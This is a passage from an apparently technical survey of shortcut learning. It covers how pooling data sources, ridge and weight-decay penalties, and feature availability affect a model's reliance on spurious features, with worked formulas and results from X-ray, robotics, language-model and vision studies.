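In the photographs of two kinds of animal, the background matches the label 95% of the time, so a set of 10,000 contains 500 exceptions. Adding 10,000 photographs from a source where the background is unrelated to the animal brings in 5,000 more exceptions and lowers the match to 72.5%. A network that reads the animal's shape correctly in 90% of photographs would therefore get more labels right by using the background before the addition, but by using the shape after it.

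Removing the association altogether takes much more data. With 90,000 photographs from the second source, the background would still match the label 54.5% of the time. Collecting only exceptions would take far fewer photographs, since 9,000 of them would bring the match to exactly 50%.

These calculations assume that the network can't tell the two sources apart. Suppose the new photographs all have a slight blue tint from a different camera. A network could classify the tinted photographs by shape and the others by background, and fit both sets well. The tint can also become a shortcut if one of the animals is more common in the new source.

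### Two hospitals with different rates of pneumonia

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, studied this problem in public collections of chest X-rays. Pneumonia appears in 6.82% of the 243,000 images in the MIMIC collection and 1.31% of the 113,000 in the NIH collection. Knowing the hospital helps predict which images show pneumonia only when the collections are pooled, because 92% of the pneumonia images then come from MIMIC, compared with 67% of the images without pneumonia. The odds of pneumonia are about 5.5 times as high for a MIMIC image as for an NIH image.

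Suppose an X-ray shows a faint shadow that is 20 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, at both hospitals. A model that can't identify the hospital should put the probability of pneumonia at 52%, while one that can should put it at 59% for a MIMIC patient and 21% for an NIH patient. If both models diagnose pneumonia above 50%, only the one that recognises the hospital will miss an NIH patient who has pneumonia and this shadow. Like the metal token on X-ray scans, recognising the hospital is a shortcut that helps on an i.i.d. test but can mislead the model at a third hospital.

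The shortcut only works if the hospitals differ in both label frequency and image appearance. Recognising the hospital would be useless if the label frequencies were equal, and the model couldn't recognise it if the images looked alike. Neural networks can tell X-rays from different hospitals apart using very little of the image. Compton and colleagues trained networks to identify the source from the 8 by 8 pixels at the centre of each image. The networks distinguished MIMIC and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images 99.6% of the time, and identified which of the four collections an image came from 73% of the time. A simple classifier could also identify the hospital almost perfectly from the internal activations of networks trained only to detect disease, even for hospitals that were not in those networks' training data.

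### Pooling four X-ray collections

Compton and colleagues tested how often pooling does harm, using every ordered pair of the four collections with each of nine yes/no labels, such as pneumonia, an enlarged heart and "no finding", for a total of 108 settings. In each setting, they compared a network trained on one hospital's images with a network trained on images from that hospital and a second one. They tested both networks on new images from both hospitals and recorded the worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among four groups, the patients with and without the label at each hospital. This design favours pooling because only the pooled network has trained on images from both hospitals.

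Worst-group accuracy nevertheless fell in 47 settings (43%). When the researchers cut each pooled dataset to the size of the single hospital's, accuracy fell in 51% of settings. Having more images therefore helped somewhat, but often not enough to make up for the change in composition.

If the hospital shortcut caused these losses, accuracy should have risen for patients whose hospital predicts the right diagnosis and fallen for the exceptions, such as ill patients at the hospital where the disease is rarer. This happened in 37 of the 47 settings. This pattern is better evidence of the shortcut than the drop in worst-group accuracy, which could also occur if adding a hospital with few cases made the network less likely to diagnose the disease at any hospital. The losses in the other ten settings may have a different cause, such as hospitals labelling the same disease differently.

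For most diseases, the losses were larger the rarer the disease was at the added hospital relative to the original one. Adding a hospital almost always helped with detecting an enlarged heart, even though the share of images with that label ranges from 2.5% to 17% across the collections, but it rarely helped with pneumonia. An enlarged heart is easier to detect, and Compton and colleagues suggest that the networks therefore relied less on which hospital an image came from.

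### Balancing the sources

If unequal disease rates create the shortcut, an obvious fix is to make them equal. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding disease-free images from the hospital with the lower rate. In the pneumonia example, this means throwing away about 91,000 of the 113,000 NIH images.

Balancing raised worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 settings where pooling had done harm, but the balanced pair beat the single hospital in only 33 of them. Balancing made results worse in 26 of the 61 settings where pooling had helped, probably because of the lost images. When dataset size was held fixed, the share of settings with a decrease fell from 27% to 16%. The harm from discarding data also depends on model size, since an oversized model can memorise the exceptions.

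Repeating the exceptions avoids that loss. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays where the patient's sex matched the diagnosis 95% of the time. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 50%. An ordinary network scored 79% on a test set with no link between sex and disease, and 46% when the link was reversed. When they repeated the patients whose sex did not match the diagnosis until the groups were balanced, the scores were 88% and 84%.

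Both methods require someone to know the shortcut and label it. Müller and Berens cite earlier work on COVID-19 X-rays in which nearly all positive cases came from one source. The models could use several redundant cues to the source, including markers and image borders, and a model that loses one cue may switch to another.

### How strong the association has to be

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, trained small classifiers on top of six pathology foundation models, which are large networks trained on many tissue images for others to build on. They kept the number of training slides the same while increasing the association between hospital and diagnosis from none to complete in five steps, and tested the classifiers on slides with no such association. Accuracy fell as the association grew, across models and datasets, although two models that had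 also learned from text lost little accuracy on one breast cancer dataset. A standard statistical correction for differences between hospitals lowered the overall score in 34 of 48 combinations.

The decline need not be gradual. Müller and Berens also varied the strength of the association and measured how much AUROC their remedies recovered on a test set where the association was reversed. For handwritten digits with line thickness as the shortcut, there was little to recover when the shortcut matched the label up to 85% of the time. At 95%, most remedies recovered 5 to 10 points, and at 98%, the best recovered 25 to 30. For the X-rays with sex as the shortcut, several remedies already helped at 70% to 85%. A new source that lowers the match from 98% to 85% might therefore solve the problem in one task but leave much of it in another.

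How similar a new source should be depends on where the model will be used. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, predicted deaths in intensive care and tested only on patients from the original hospital. For one hospital, a simple linear model had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Similar sources therefore suit a model that will be used only at the original hospital. But they tend to share that hospital's associations, so they are less likely to supply the exceptions to those associations that a model needs to work elsewhere.

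### Robots trained on fragmented data

A robot dataset can be large and varied overall yet full of shortcuts. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, examined Open X-Embodiment, which combines over a million recorded robot episodes from many laboratories. Each laboratory typically contributes a few scenes, camera angles and tasks, which hardly overlap with those from other laboratories. In a simulator, they told three models trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one laboratory's data. All three instead picked up a can of cola, a task found only in another laboratory's data.

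To analyse the problem, Xing and colleagues take a relevant factor $u$, such as the position of the object, and an irrelevant one $v$, such as the camera angle. They measure the association with the normalised mutual information

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)},$$

where $I(u,v)$ is the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other and $H$ is entropy, the number of bits needed to specify a factor. The value is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Suppose a dataset has two equally large parts, with $u$ and $v$ independent inside each part. If the parts have no positions or camera angles in common, then

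$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ is the sum of the four entropies inside the parts. With one position and one angle per part, $C=0$ and the association is complete. With four equally common positions and four equally common angles per part, each entropy is 2 bits, so $C=8$ and the association falls to one third.

However, the camera angle still reveals with certainty which part an example comes from. More variety inside the parts only makes that one bit a smaller share of what there is to know. Removing it takes overlap between the parts, for which Xing and colleagues give the bound

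$$\bar I(u,v)\le\frac{4-O}{C+4-O}.$$

Here $O$ runs from 0, when the parts share no values, to 4, when they share all of them. The bound holds only if the shared values are equally common in both parts. Suppose each factor has two values, and the first value of each factor appears 90% of the time in one part and 10% of the time in the other. Then $O=4$ and the bound is zero, but the association is about 0.32. The two hospitals have a similar problem, because both have patients with and without pneumonia but in different proportions.

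The simulated experiments paired each of two ranges of camera angles with its own set of object positions, then tested the models on the swapped pairs. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced reliance on the angle in all three models. More object positions helped the two models that read instructions but not the one that used images alone. Added variety did harm when each task had its own camera angle. Going from two angles to ten in this way cut one model's success on the swapped pairs to zero, because the change split the data into ten fragments.

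Xing and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on a real robot arm, using recordings of one object from one angle and another object from a second angle. When they swapped the angles, the model succeeded in 20% of tests. Adding recordings of a third object from both angles raised this to 75% and eliminated the shortcut behaviour they had been scoring. The angle didn't determine the task in the new recordings, so the model had to use the instruction, even though none of them showed the original objects from the swapped angles.

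Generating the missing views by computer also helped, but less, giving a 55% success rate. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that such synthetic variety improves robustness only until it reaches a certain share of the training data.

### Sentence structure and subject area

Instruction datasets for language models also combine many sources, and each source often has its own fixed wordings. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn to associate a subject area with a sentence structure, defined as a sequence of parts of speech. They took OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, already trained on trillions of tokens, and fine-tuned them on about 21,600 facts. Each type of fact had its own sentence structure.

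The largest instruction-tuned model completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual wording and 40% in a wording from another subject area. When key words were replaced with their opposites but the structure stayed the same, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time. Accuracy on paraphrases from the same subject area rose from 53% for the smallest model to 84% for the largest, but on paraphrases from another area it rose only from 44% to 50%. Broad pretraining therefore did not stop a small, fragmented dataset from creating a new shortcut.

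The evidence is weaker for models that Shaib and colleagues didn't train themselves. When GPT-4o judged the mood of tweets using reworded prompts, its accuracy was 69% with wordings classed as familiar and 36% with those classed as unfamiliar. But they classed a wording as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it, so some of the gap would appear even without a shortcut. They also note that they don't know whether GPT-4o was trained on the dataset.

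### Does very broad training solve the problem?

Developers now train models on billions of examples from across the web, and a collection this varied might contain exceptions to almost every shortcut. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, by Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), tests this possibility on 194 models that match images with text, trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs.

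In one benchmark, models classify the hair colour of celebrities, and blonde men are the exceptions. In another, UrbanCars, they classify cars as urban or country types, while both the background and a nearby object may be misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose with the amount of training data on both benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.57 for hair colour and 0.41 for UrbanCars. Its correlation with the number of parameters was 0.48 for hair colour and almost zero for UrbanCars. Among models that differed only in size, the larger ones scored 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars on average, although gains were about as common as losses.

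These are correlations between models that differ in many ways. The models trained on CommonPool, an unfiltered web collection available in four sizes, give a closer view of the amount of data, although their architectures differ too:

| Image-text pairs | Accuracy on ordinary photographs (ImageNet) | Worst group, hair colour | Worst group, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 3.8% | 44.4% | 21.2% |
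| 128 million | 23.8% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| 1 billion | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| 12.8 billion | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |

Much of the improvement probably comes from better recognition in general. The correlation between accuracy and the amount of data was 0.53 on car images where both cues pointed the right way and 0.54 on those where both pointed the wrong way. These correlations don't show that the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of image closed.

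Sarridis and colleagues also attribute gains of up to 25 points to careful data selection, based on two different collections of over two billion pairs. Their averages for filtered and unfiltered versions of the same billion-pair collection are more mixed. The filtered version's average is 28 points higher on hair colour, but there is no difference on UrbanCars.

Other comparisons also suggest that broad training improves robustness but does not guarantee it. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP, a widely used family of image-text models, is more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers are, and that larger versions do better. It also found over 220 failure cases, some from spurious visual cues and others from ambiguous words or text inside the image. In pathology, *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a comparison of 20 foundation models by Kömen and colleagues, in which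 robustness to differences between hospitals correlated with the amount of training data (0.69), but no model was fully robust. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) traces a substantial share of such models' errors to similar-looking images from the same hospital. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) found that broad pretraining on brain scans helped, but the models still failed to transfer between 17 public datasets.

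Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for shortcuts that remain after broad training. They collected questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, kept those where a misleading cue seemed responsible, and checked the cue with generated images. They found 124 shortcuts, such as taking an umbrella as a sign of rain on a sunny day. All 15 models they tested did worse than guessing on the original questions. OpenAI's o3, then one of the company's strongest models, scored 29%, compared with 41% for guessing. Because the questions came from one model's mistakes, these scores show that models share shortcuts, but they don't measure how often those shortcuts cause errors in ordinary use.

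In their fine-tuning experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters was tested on questions about shortcuts held out from the training data. It scored 35.2% before fine-tuning and 78.4% after training on generated exceptions to other shortcuts. So varied exceptions can help even with shortcuts that the training data doesn't cover. However, accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points. The model may have partly learned to avoid the obvious answer, which is usually right outside this test.

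### When added data removes a shortcut

Whether new data removes a shortcut depends on the mixture it produces, and on what the model can recognise in that mixture:

- The new examples must break the link between the shortcut and the label. They can do this directly, with exceptions, or indirectly, as the recordings of a third object did for the robot arm.
- If the intended feature is sufficient, the exceptions must be common enough for the model to do better by following that feature, given how well it can extract it. If the intended feature is not sufficient, the best predictor keeps using the shortcut until it adds no information about the label in the pooled data.
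- The exceptions must not all carry a recognisable mark of their source. Otherwise the model can learn a separate rule for that source and keep the shortcut everywhere else.
- The new source must not combine a different label frequency with a different appearance, or the source itself can become a shortcut.

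## How regularisation changes reliance on shortcut features

A weight penalty doesn't change the training data, so it can't remove the association between a shortcut and the label. It can only change how a model divides its weight between the shortcut and the intended feature. Sometimes it shifts weight towards the shortcut, and it can make linear regression rely on a shortcut that unpenalised regression would ignore.

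### Two correlated features

Suppose an intended feature $x_1$ and a shortcut $x_2$ each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. The label is $x_1$ plus random noise, so the intended feature is sufficient. With unlimited data, ridge regression picks the weights that minimise

$$(1-w_1)^2-2\rho(1-w_1)w_2+w_2^2+\lambda(w_1^2+w_2^2).$$

The first three terms are the excess error. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

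$$w_1=\frac{1+\lambda-\rho^2}{(1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2},\qquad w_2=\frac{\lambda\rho}{(1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2}.$$

The shortcut's weight is zero at λ = 0 and positive for every λ above that. For a correlation of 0.9, the results are:

| λ | Intended weight | Shortcut weight | Excess error, i.i.d. test | Excess error, shortcut unrelated to intended feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.015 | 0.126 |
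| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.066 | 0.348 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.720 | 0.843 |

The shortcut's weight peaks at λ = 0.44. At higher λ, both weights fall, but the ratio of the shortcut's weight to the intended feature's keeps rising towards 0.9.

Splitting the weight between the two features lowers the penalty because the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Moving a tenth of the weight to the shortcut changes the weights from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1) and lowers the sum of squares from 1 to 0.82. With λ = 0.1, this reduces the penalty by 0.018. The two features usually have similar values, so the prediction hardly changes and the excess error rises by only 0.002, a ninth of the reduction in the penalty.

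The shrinkage formula $d/(d+\lambda)$, which explains why a penalty removes chance specks, gives the same result. The principal directions here are the sum of the two features, with variance $d = 1.9$, and their difference, with variance $d = 0.1$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the model keeps 95% of its unpenalised weight on the sum but only 50% on the difference. Only the difference can show which of the two features the label follows, and the penalty shrinks the weight on it heavily because its variance is low.

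### Should one use no penalty, then?

With unlimited data, λ = 0 is best on every test in the table. With 20 observations and a noise variance of 1, things look different. The formula for the best penalty on an i.i.d. test, $p\sigma^2/(n\lVert w\rVert^2)$, still holds in this example and gives λ = 0.1, so the shortcut gets an average weight of 0.23. Without a penalty its weight averages zero, but it typically lands about 0.5 above or below that, depending on the sample. If the shortcut then loses its link with the intended feature, the expected excess error is about 0.53 without the penalty and 0.28 with it. (These figures treat the correlation in the sample as exactly 0.9.)

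So a penalty can make a model rely systematically on a shortcut and still improve its o.o.d. score, because it removes more random error than it adds systematic error. With 2,000 observations there is little random error to remove, so keeping λ at 0.1 would give an o.o.d. excess error of about 0.13, compared with 0.005 for no penalty.

Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) prove a more general version in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*. Suppose the inputs change in deployment but the label still depends on them in the same way, as in the two-feature example. If there are fewer features than training examples, the best penalty for the o.o.d. test is never negative. When the true weights have no preferred direction, it is the same as the best penalty for an i.i.d. test.

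If the label's dependence on the inputs also changes, however, the best penalty can be negative, which rewards large weights. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the best λ fell from 1.03 to −0.48 when Patil and colleagues removed three of the digits from the test distribution.

### The penalty that validation picks

Real inputs have thousands of dimensions. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, extend the analysis to inputs with $d$ intended features $x$ and $d$ shortcut features $s$. To measure reliance on the shortcut, they replace the intended part of an input with one from an unrelated example, for instance by putting a truck in front of a boat's blue background. They then compute the covariance between the model's output and the label that belonged to the background:

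$$\mathcal C=\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(\tilde x,s),\,y\big).$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the replacement and $y$ is the original label, "boat". A model that ignores the background has $\mathcal C=0$. In the two-feature example, $\mathcal C$ is 0.9 times the shortcut's weight, so it peaks at 0.28.

A high $\mathcal C$ guarantees some out-of-distribution error. If the outputs and the noiseless labels both have mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error on inputs whose parts are drawn independently is at least $2-2\sqrt{1-\mathcal C^2}$, which is 0.27 for $\mathcal C=0.5$.

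At zero penalty, and with enough examples for regression to have a single solution, $\mathcal C$ averages exactly zero over the noise in the labels. Unpenalised regression recovers the true weights plus an error that comes only from this noise, which has nothing to do with the shortcut. For any positive penalty, Bombari and Mondelli prove that $\mathcal C$ is close to

$$\theta^{\top}\Sigma(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}P_s\Sigma\,\theta$$

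when the number of examples $n$ and the dimension $d$ are both large. Here $\theta$ holds the true weights, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and $P_s$ keeps the shortcut coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The number $\tau$ is an effective penalty, the solution of

$$1-\frac{\lambda}{\tau}=\frac1n\operatorname{tr}\big((\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\Sigma\big).$$

With unlimited data, $\tau$ equals λ, and for two features the formula reduces to the one above. With limited data $\tau$ is larger, so the same λ acts as a stronger penalty.

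In Bombari and Mondelli's analysis, as the penalty strength λ rises from zero, the i.i.d. test loss first falls and later rises. Reliance on the shortcut rises at first and falls only when the penalty is strong enough to shrink the model's whole output. They prove that, under certain conditions, the λ with the lowest i.i.d. loss lies in the range where reliance is still rising. A developer who tunes λ on ordinary validation data therefore ends up with a model that has some systematic reliance on the shortcut, and a slightly weaker penalty would reduce that reliance.

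This pattern appeared in simulated data and in Color-MNIST, a set of handwritten zeros and ones in which colour usually matches the digit. (The paper describes the colouring in two ways, which imply a match in about 93% or 98% of training images.) As the penalty λ increased through values around 0.1, the i.i.d. loss fell while reliance on the shortcut rose. Reliance peaked near λ = 1 in the simulation and near λ = 10 on the digits.

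The proof requires the intended features to be uncorrelated with each other and to have equal variance. For pairs of features with a correlation of 0.9 and a noise variance of 1, it also needs roughly 4,200 examples per input dimension. The full MNIST dataset, which Bombari and Mondelli mention as having many examples for its dimension, has about 30 per dimension. But this data condition is sufficient, not necessary, and looks far stricter than it has to be. In the two-feature example, the best penalty is already well below the peak at 0.44 with 20 observations.

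More importantly, the label must be a linear function of the intended features plus noise, so that the shortcut adds no information. The main theorems also assume normally distributed inputs, although there is a version for less regular data.

### Wide models behave as if penalised

Setting λ close to zero does not always avoid the problem. Bombari and Mondelli trained a two-layer neural network on Color-MNIST and on CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks. Unlike linear regression, the network still relied clearly on the shortcut at that setting.

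To explain this, they analysed a *random-features model*, a network whose first layer has fixed random weights and whose second layer is trained. Each unit in the first layer computes a random weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a curved activation function. The unit's response is the sum of a part that is linear in the inputs and a nonlinear remainder. When there are far more units than examples, the remainders for any two examples are almost uncorrelated, so they act on the other weights like a ridge penalty, as the thousands of weak features did in benign overfitting.

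The model's predictions then approach those of linear regression with the penalty

$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2}+\frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda ,$$

where $p$ is the number of units, $\mu_1$ measures the linear part of the activation function and $\tilde\mu^2$ the size of its remainder. The first term stays positive even at λ = 0. With 800 input dimensions and 2,000 examples, it is around 0.05 for tanh, a common S-shaped activation function, and around 0.005 for a function that is almost a straight line. As the theory predicts, the tanh model relied on the shortcut without any explicit penalty and the nearly linear one hardly did.

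The implied penalty is proportional to $d/n$, so it shrinks as the data grow relative to the input dimension. Ten times as many examples of the same size would reduce the tanh figure to about 0.005. More data of the same kind can reduce this form of shortcut reliance because the intended features are sufficient. Using larger images as well would cancel some of this reduction. The theorem doesn't cover networks that also train their first layer, so it is only an analogy for the two-layer network.

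In another experiment with the boats and trucks, Bombari and Mondelli kept λ at 1 and varied the shortcut by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the background. They treated the central 22 by 22 pixels as the object and everything around them as background. Both linear regression and the random-features model relied less on the background as it became noisier. Their i.i.d. loss also rose, because the background had helped them on i.i.d. tests.

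### When a penalty reduces reliance

If the intended feature isn't sufficient, the same tendency to spread weight can reduce reliance on the shortcut. In the earlier example with two noisy measurements of the label, unpenalised regression gave the intended feature a weight of 0.17 and the shortcut 0.67. A ridge penalty with λ = 1 changes these to 0.22 and 0.35. The expected error when the shortcut is no longer connected to the label falls from 1.28 to 0.81. But the i.i.d. error rises from 0.17 to 0.27, so ordinary tuning would not select this penalty.

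A penalty can also help if it is larger for the shortcut than for the intended solution. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalise this in *Beyond What Seems Necessary* for models that apply the same step repeatedly, as language models do when they reason at length. They write a model as the sum of a structured part, which performs similarly on i.i.d. and o.o.d. tests, and a shortcut part, which doesn't generalise to o.o.d. tests. The o.o.d. loss is at most a constant times the sum of the lowest i.i.d. loss the structured part can reach alone and the penalty on the weights that reach it. The constant is small only if the penalty tightly limits the shortcut part.

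In the worked example, each input is a list of eight values, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is twice the second value. The first value is always +1 in training and −1 in the out-of-distribution test. The structured part can multiply a value by at most 1.1 per step, so it needs eight steps to double it. The shortcut part is a lookup table with an entry for each of the 128 possible training inputs. When the table is filled in, the squares of its entries sum to 128 × 2² = 512. The structured part can reuse one weight of 1.09 for all eight multiplications, so its sum of squares is about 1.2.

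The i.i.d. loss stays below 0.006 for any number of steps. The o.o.d. loss is at least 0.81 with one step, which is too few for the structured part to do the task, and at most 0.056 with eight or more steps.

A penalty on total squared weight strongly discourages a lookup table, which needs a separate entry for every input. It does much less to discourage a model from using the location of a star or moon, because that takes very little total squared weight. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't rule out natural-seeming shortcuts that the penalty barely discourages. Their experiments varied the length of reasoning rather than the penalty, so they don't test the penalty's role directly. When they fine-tuned a language model on polynomial equations, its accuracy on new equations stopped improving at a limit of 256 reasoning tokens, but its accuracy on a different kind of arithmetic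 kept rising up to a limit of 4,096.

What a feature costs also depends on the form of the penalty. Treny Ortega (2026), in *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2*, trained small networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones and twos. Extra inputs carried a shortcut that matched the label 95% of the time. In one version it occupied 4 inputs, like a bright patch, and in the other it was spread over 196, like a faint tint, with the same total strength. The test reversed the shortcut, and Treny Ortega compared penalties at strengths that gave equal training loss:

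| Training method | Accuracy with shortcut on 4 inputs | Accuracy with shortcut on 196 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with an ordinary squared-weight penalty | 46.9% | 46.9% |
| AdamW with weight decay | 76.8% | 24.0% |

As the squared-weight penalty grew stronger, the networks relied more on the shortcut, as in the linear theory. This penalty does not depend on how many inputs carry the shortcut. Strong weight decay in AdamW behaves more like a cap on each weight. If no weight can exceed $B$, a unit's response to a shortcut spread evenly over $k$ inputs can be at most $B\sqrt k$. This limit is $2B$ for the patch and $14B$ for the tint, so the cap restricts the response to the patch much more.

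Neither version gives a reason to use strong decay, since AdamW scored about 96% on both without any. The decay strengths were also around 20, far above the usual 0.1 for language models. The differences between the methods shrank when the shortcut was less reliable, and AdamW's disadvantage on the tint disappeared when the shortcut was twice as strong.

Regularisation at ordinary strengths may only slightly increase or decrease reliance on shortcut features. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared tuned weight decay with none and found that measures of unequal performance between groups changed by less than 0.5% in most cases. Strong penalties can have a larger effect when training also gives extra weight to examples that the shortcut gets wrong, because the penalties keep the model from memorising those examples.

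### Penalties aimed at suspected shortcuts

*Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) describes SITAR, a method that penalises a classifier for relying on suspected shortcuts. An encoder network compresses each image into a list of numbers $z_j$, and its training encourages each number to capture a separate property, such as colour. SITAR then computes $v_j$, the size of the correlation between $z_j$ and the label. It adds random noise to each $z_j$ in proportion to $v_j$, and trains the classifier to predict the label from the noisy numbers and to give nearly the same output as it would without the noise.

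For small amounts of noise, this is roughly equivalent to adding the penalty

$$\alpha^2\sum_j v_j^2\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}\right)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the noise level and the derivative measures how strongly the classifier's output $f$ responds to $z_j$. (The exact expression also has a term for the curvature of $f$.) The classifier therefore pays most for responding to the numbers that correlate best with the label.

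Pal and colleagues tested SITAR on coloured digits with the relationship between colour and label reversed from training. When colour matched the label in 90% of training images, an ordinary classifier scored 27.3% and SITAR 71.5%. When colour matched in every training image, the scores were 0% and 70.3%. SITAR's second score is impressive because, without exceptions, nothing in the training data shows that colour is the wrong feature. Adding equal noise to all the numbers did not improve o.o.d. accuracy, so the improvement depended on targeting the noise. SITAR was modestly less accurate when the data had no shortcut, scoring 68.8% on an i.i.d. test compared with 74.4% for the ordinary classifier.

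SITAR doesn't need anyone to annotate the shortcut, but it assumes that the shortcut correlates with the label more strongly than the intended feature does. If the intended feature had the stronger correlation, the penalty would fall hardest on that feature instead. The coloured digits fit this assumption because Pal and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, which limits a classifier that uses only shape to about 75% accuracy. The encoder must also separate the shortcut from other properties. When Pal and colleagues weakened the part of its training that encourages this separation, o.o.d. accuracy fell to about 10%.

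Photographs are harder to separate into distinct properties. Pal and colleagues trained on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background always matched the type of bird. SITAR raised worst-group accuracy from 23.9% with ordinary training to 31.0%. For hair colour in celebrity photographs, with gender as the shortcut, SITAR raised it from 27.5% to 58.9%. On tissue images from hospitals not in the training data, SITAR scored 83.3% and ordinary training 81.6%, a difference smaller than SITAR's variation between runs.

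Other targeted penalties use different prior knowledge. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) derives a penalty on a network's internal representation. The derivation starts from a formula that splits worst-group error into two terms, one for the classifier's alignment with the shortcut and one for its alignment with the intended feature. It assumes a training set without exceptions.

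*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) examines penalties that rely on masks, which mark the parts of each input that shouldn't affect the answer. Making the masks requires knowing where the shortcut is. But on the DecoyDERM dataset, the worst-group accuracy of four such methods depended on the strength of ordinary weight decay and hardly at all on how many training examples had masks.

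## Why training favours features that are easy to extract

A model can rely on a shortcut even when the intended feature predicts the label better and training includes no weight penalty. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) explain this in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* by distinguishing two properties of a feature. A feature's *predictivity* is the share of examples that a rule based on it alone labels correctly. Its *availability* is how easily a given model can extract it from the input. In a photograph of a bird, the background may have lower predictivity than the bird but higher availability, because it fills more of the image.

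### Two hidden features

Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data so they could vary the two properties separately. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, a shortcut $z_s$ and an intended feature $z_c$. Each number is the label times a constant $\mu$, plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. A larger $\mu$ makes the number's sign match the label more often. The intended feature's predictivity was always 90%, and the shortcut's ranged from just above 50% to 90%.

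The model doesn't receive these two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 values,

$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut a larger part of the input, much as enlarging an object does in a photograph, but it doesn't change how often the shortcut is right. Hermann and colleagues also varied availability by passing a feature through several layers of a random network before adding it to the input, so that the model had more to undo.

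Some use of the shortcut is statistically correct in these data, because the two numbers have partly separate noise. With a predictivity of 85% for the shortcut, the best possible classifier gives it about 40% as much weight as the intended feature. This classifier is right 90.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the intended feature alone. The researchers therefore measured only reliance beyond this level. They recorded a model's predictions $\hat y$, written as +1 or −1, on a grid of 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$, and computed

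$$\text{reliance}=\frac1{900}\left(\Big|\sum\hat y\,\operatorname{sign}(z_s)\Big|-\Big|\sum\hat y\,\operatorname{sign}(z_c)\Big|\right).$$

A model's reliance on the shortcut is 1 if it uses only the shortcut and −1 if it uses only the intended feature. Its *shortcut bias* is its reliance minus that of the best classifier.

When two features were each 90% predictive, networks relied more on the one with higher availability. When a shortcut was amplified enough, networks relied more on it even though it was less predictive than the other feature, and one such network had a bias of 0.53 towards the shortcut. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear networks had almost none, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function was enough to produce it.

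The same thing happened with images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two hidden numbers, and trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied too much on the circle, even when the circle was less predictive. In photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, they kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and raised the background's. Accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would for the best classifier. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, improved this accuracy without changing how often the background matched the label.

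### How one feature starves another

Adding up the gradients shows how training can favour a less predictive feature. With cross-entropy loss, the size of each training example's gradient on the model's output equals the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Suppose the intended feature matches the label in all of 1,000 examples, and the shortcut matches it in 950.

1. At the start, the model gives each label a probability of 0.5. The total push towards the intended feature is 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. The push towards the shortcut is 950 × 0.5 − 50 × 0.5 = 450.
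2. The shortcut has higher availability, so a similar push changes the output much more through the shortcut than through the intended feature.
3. The model soon follows the shortcut with 95% confidence. The 950 ordinary examples now push towards the shortcut with a strength of 950 × 0.05 = 47.5, and the 50 exceptions push against it with 50 × 0.95 = 47.5. The shortcut stops growing.
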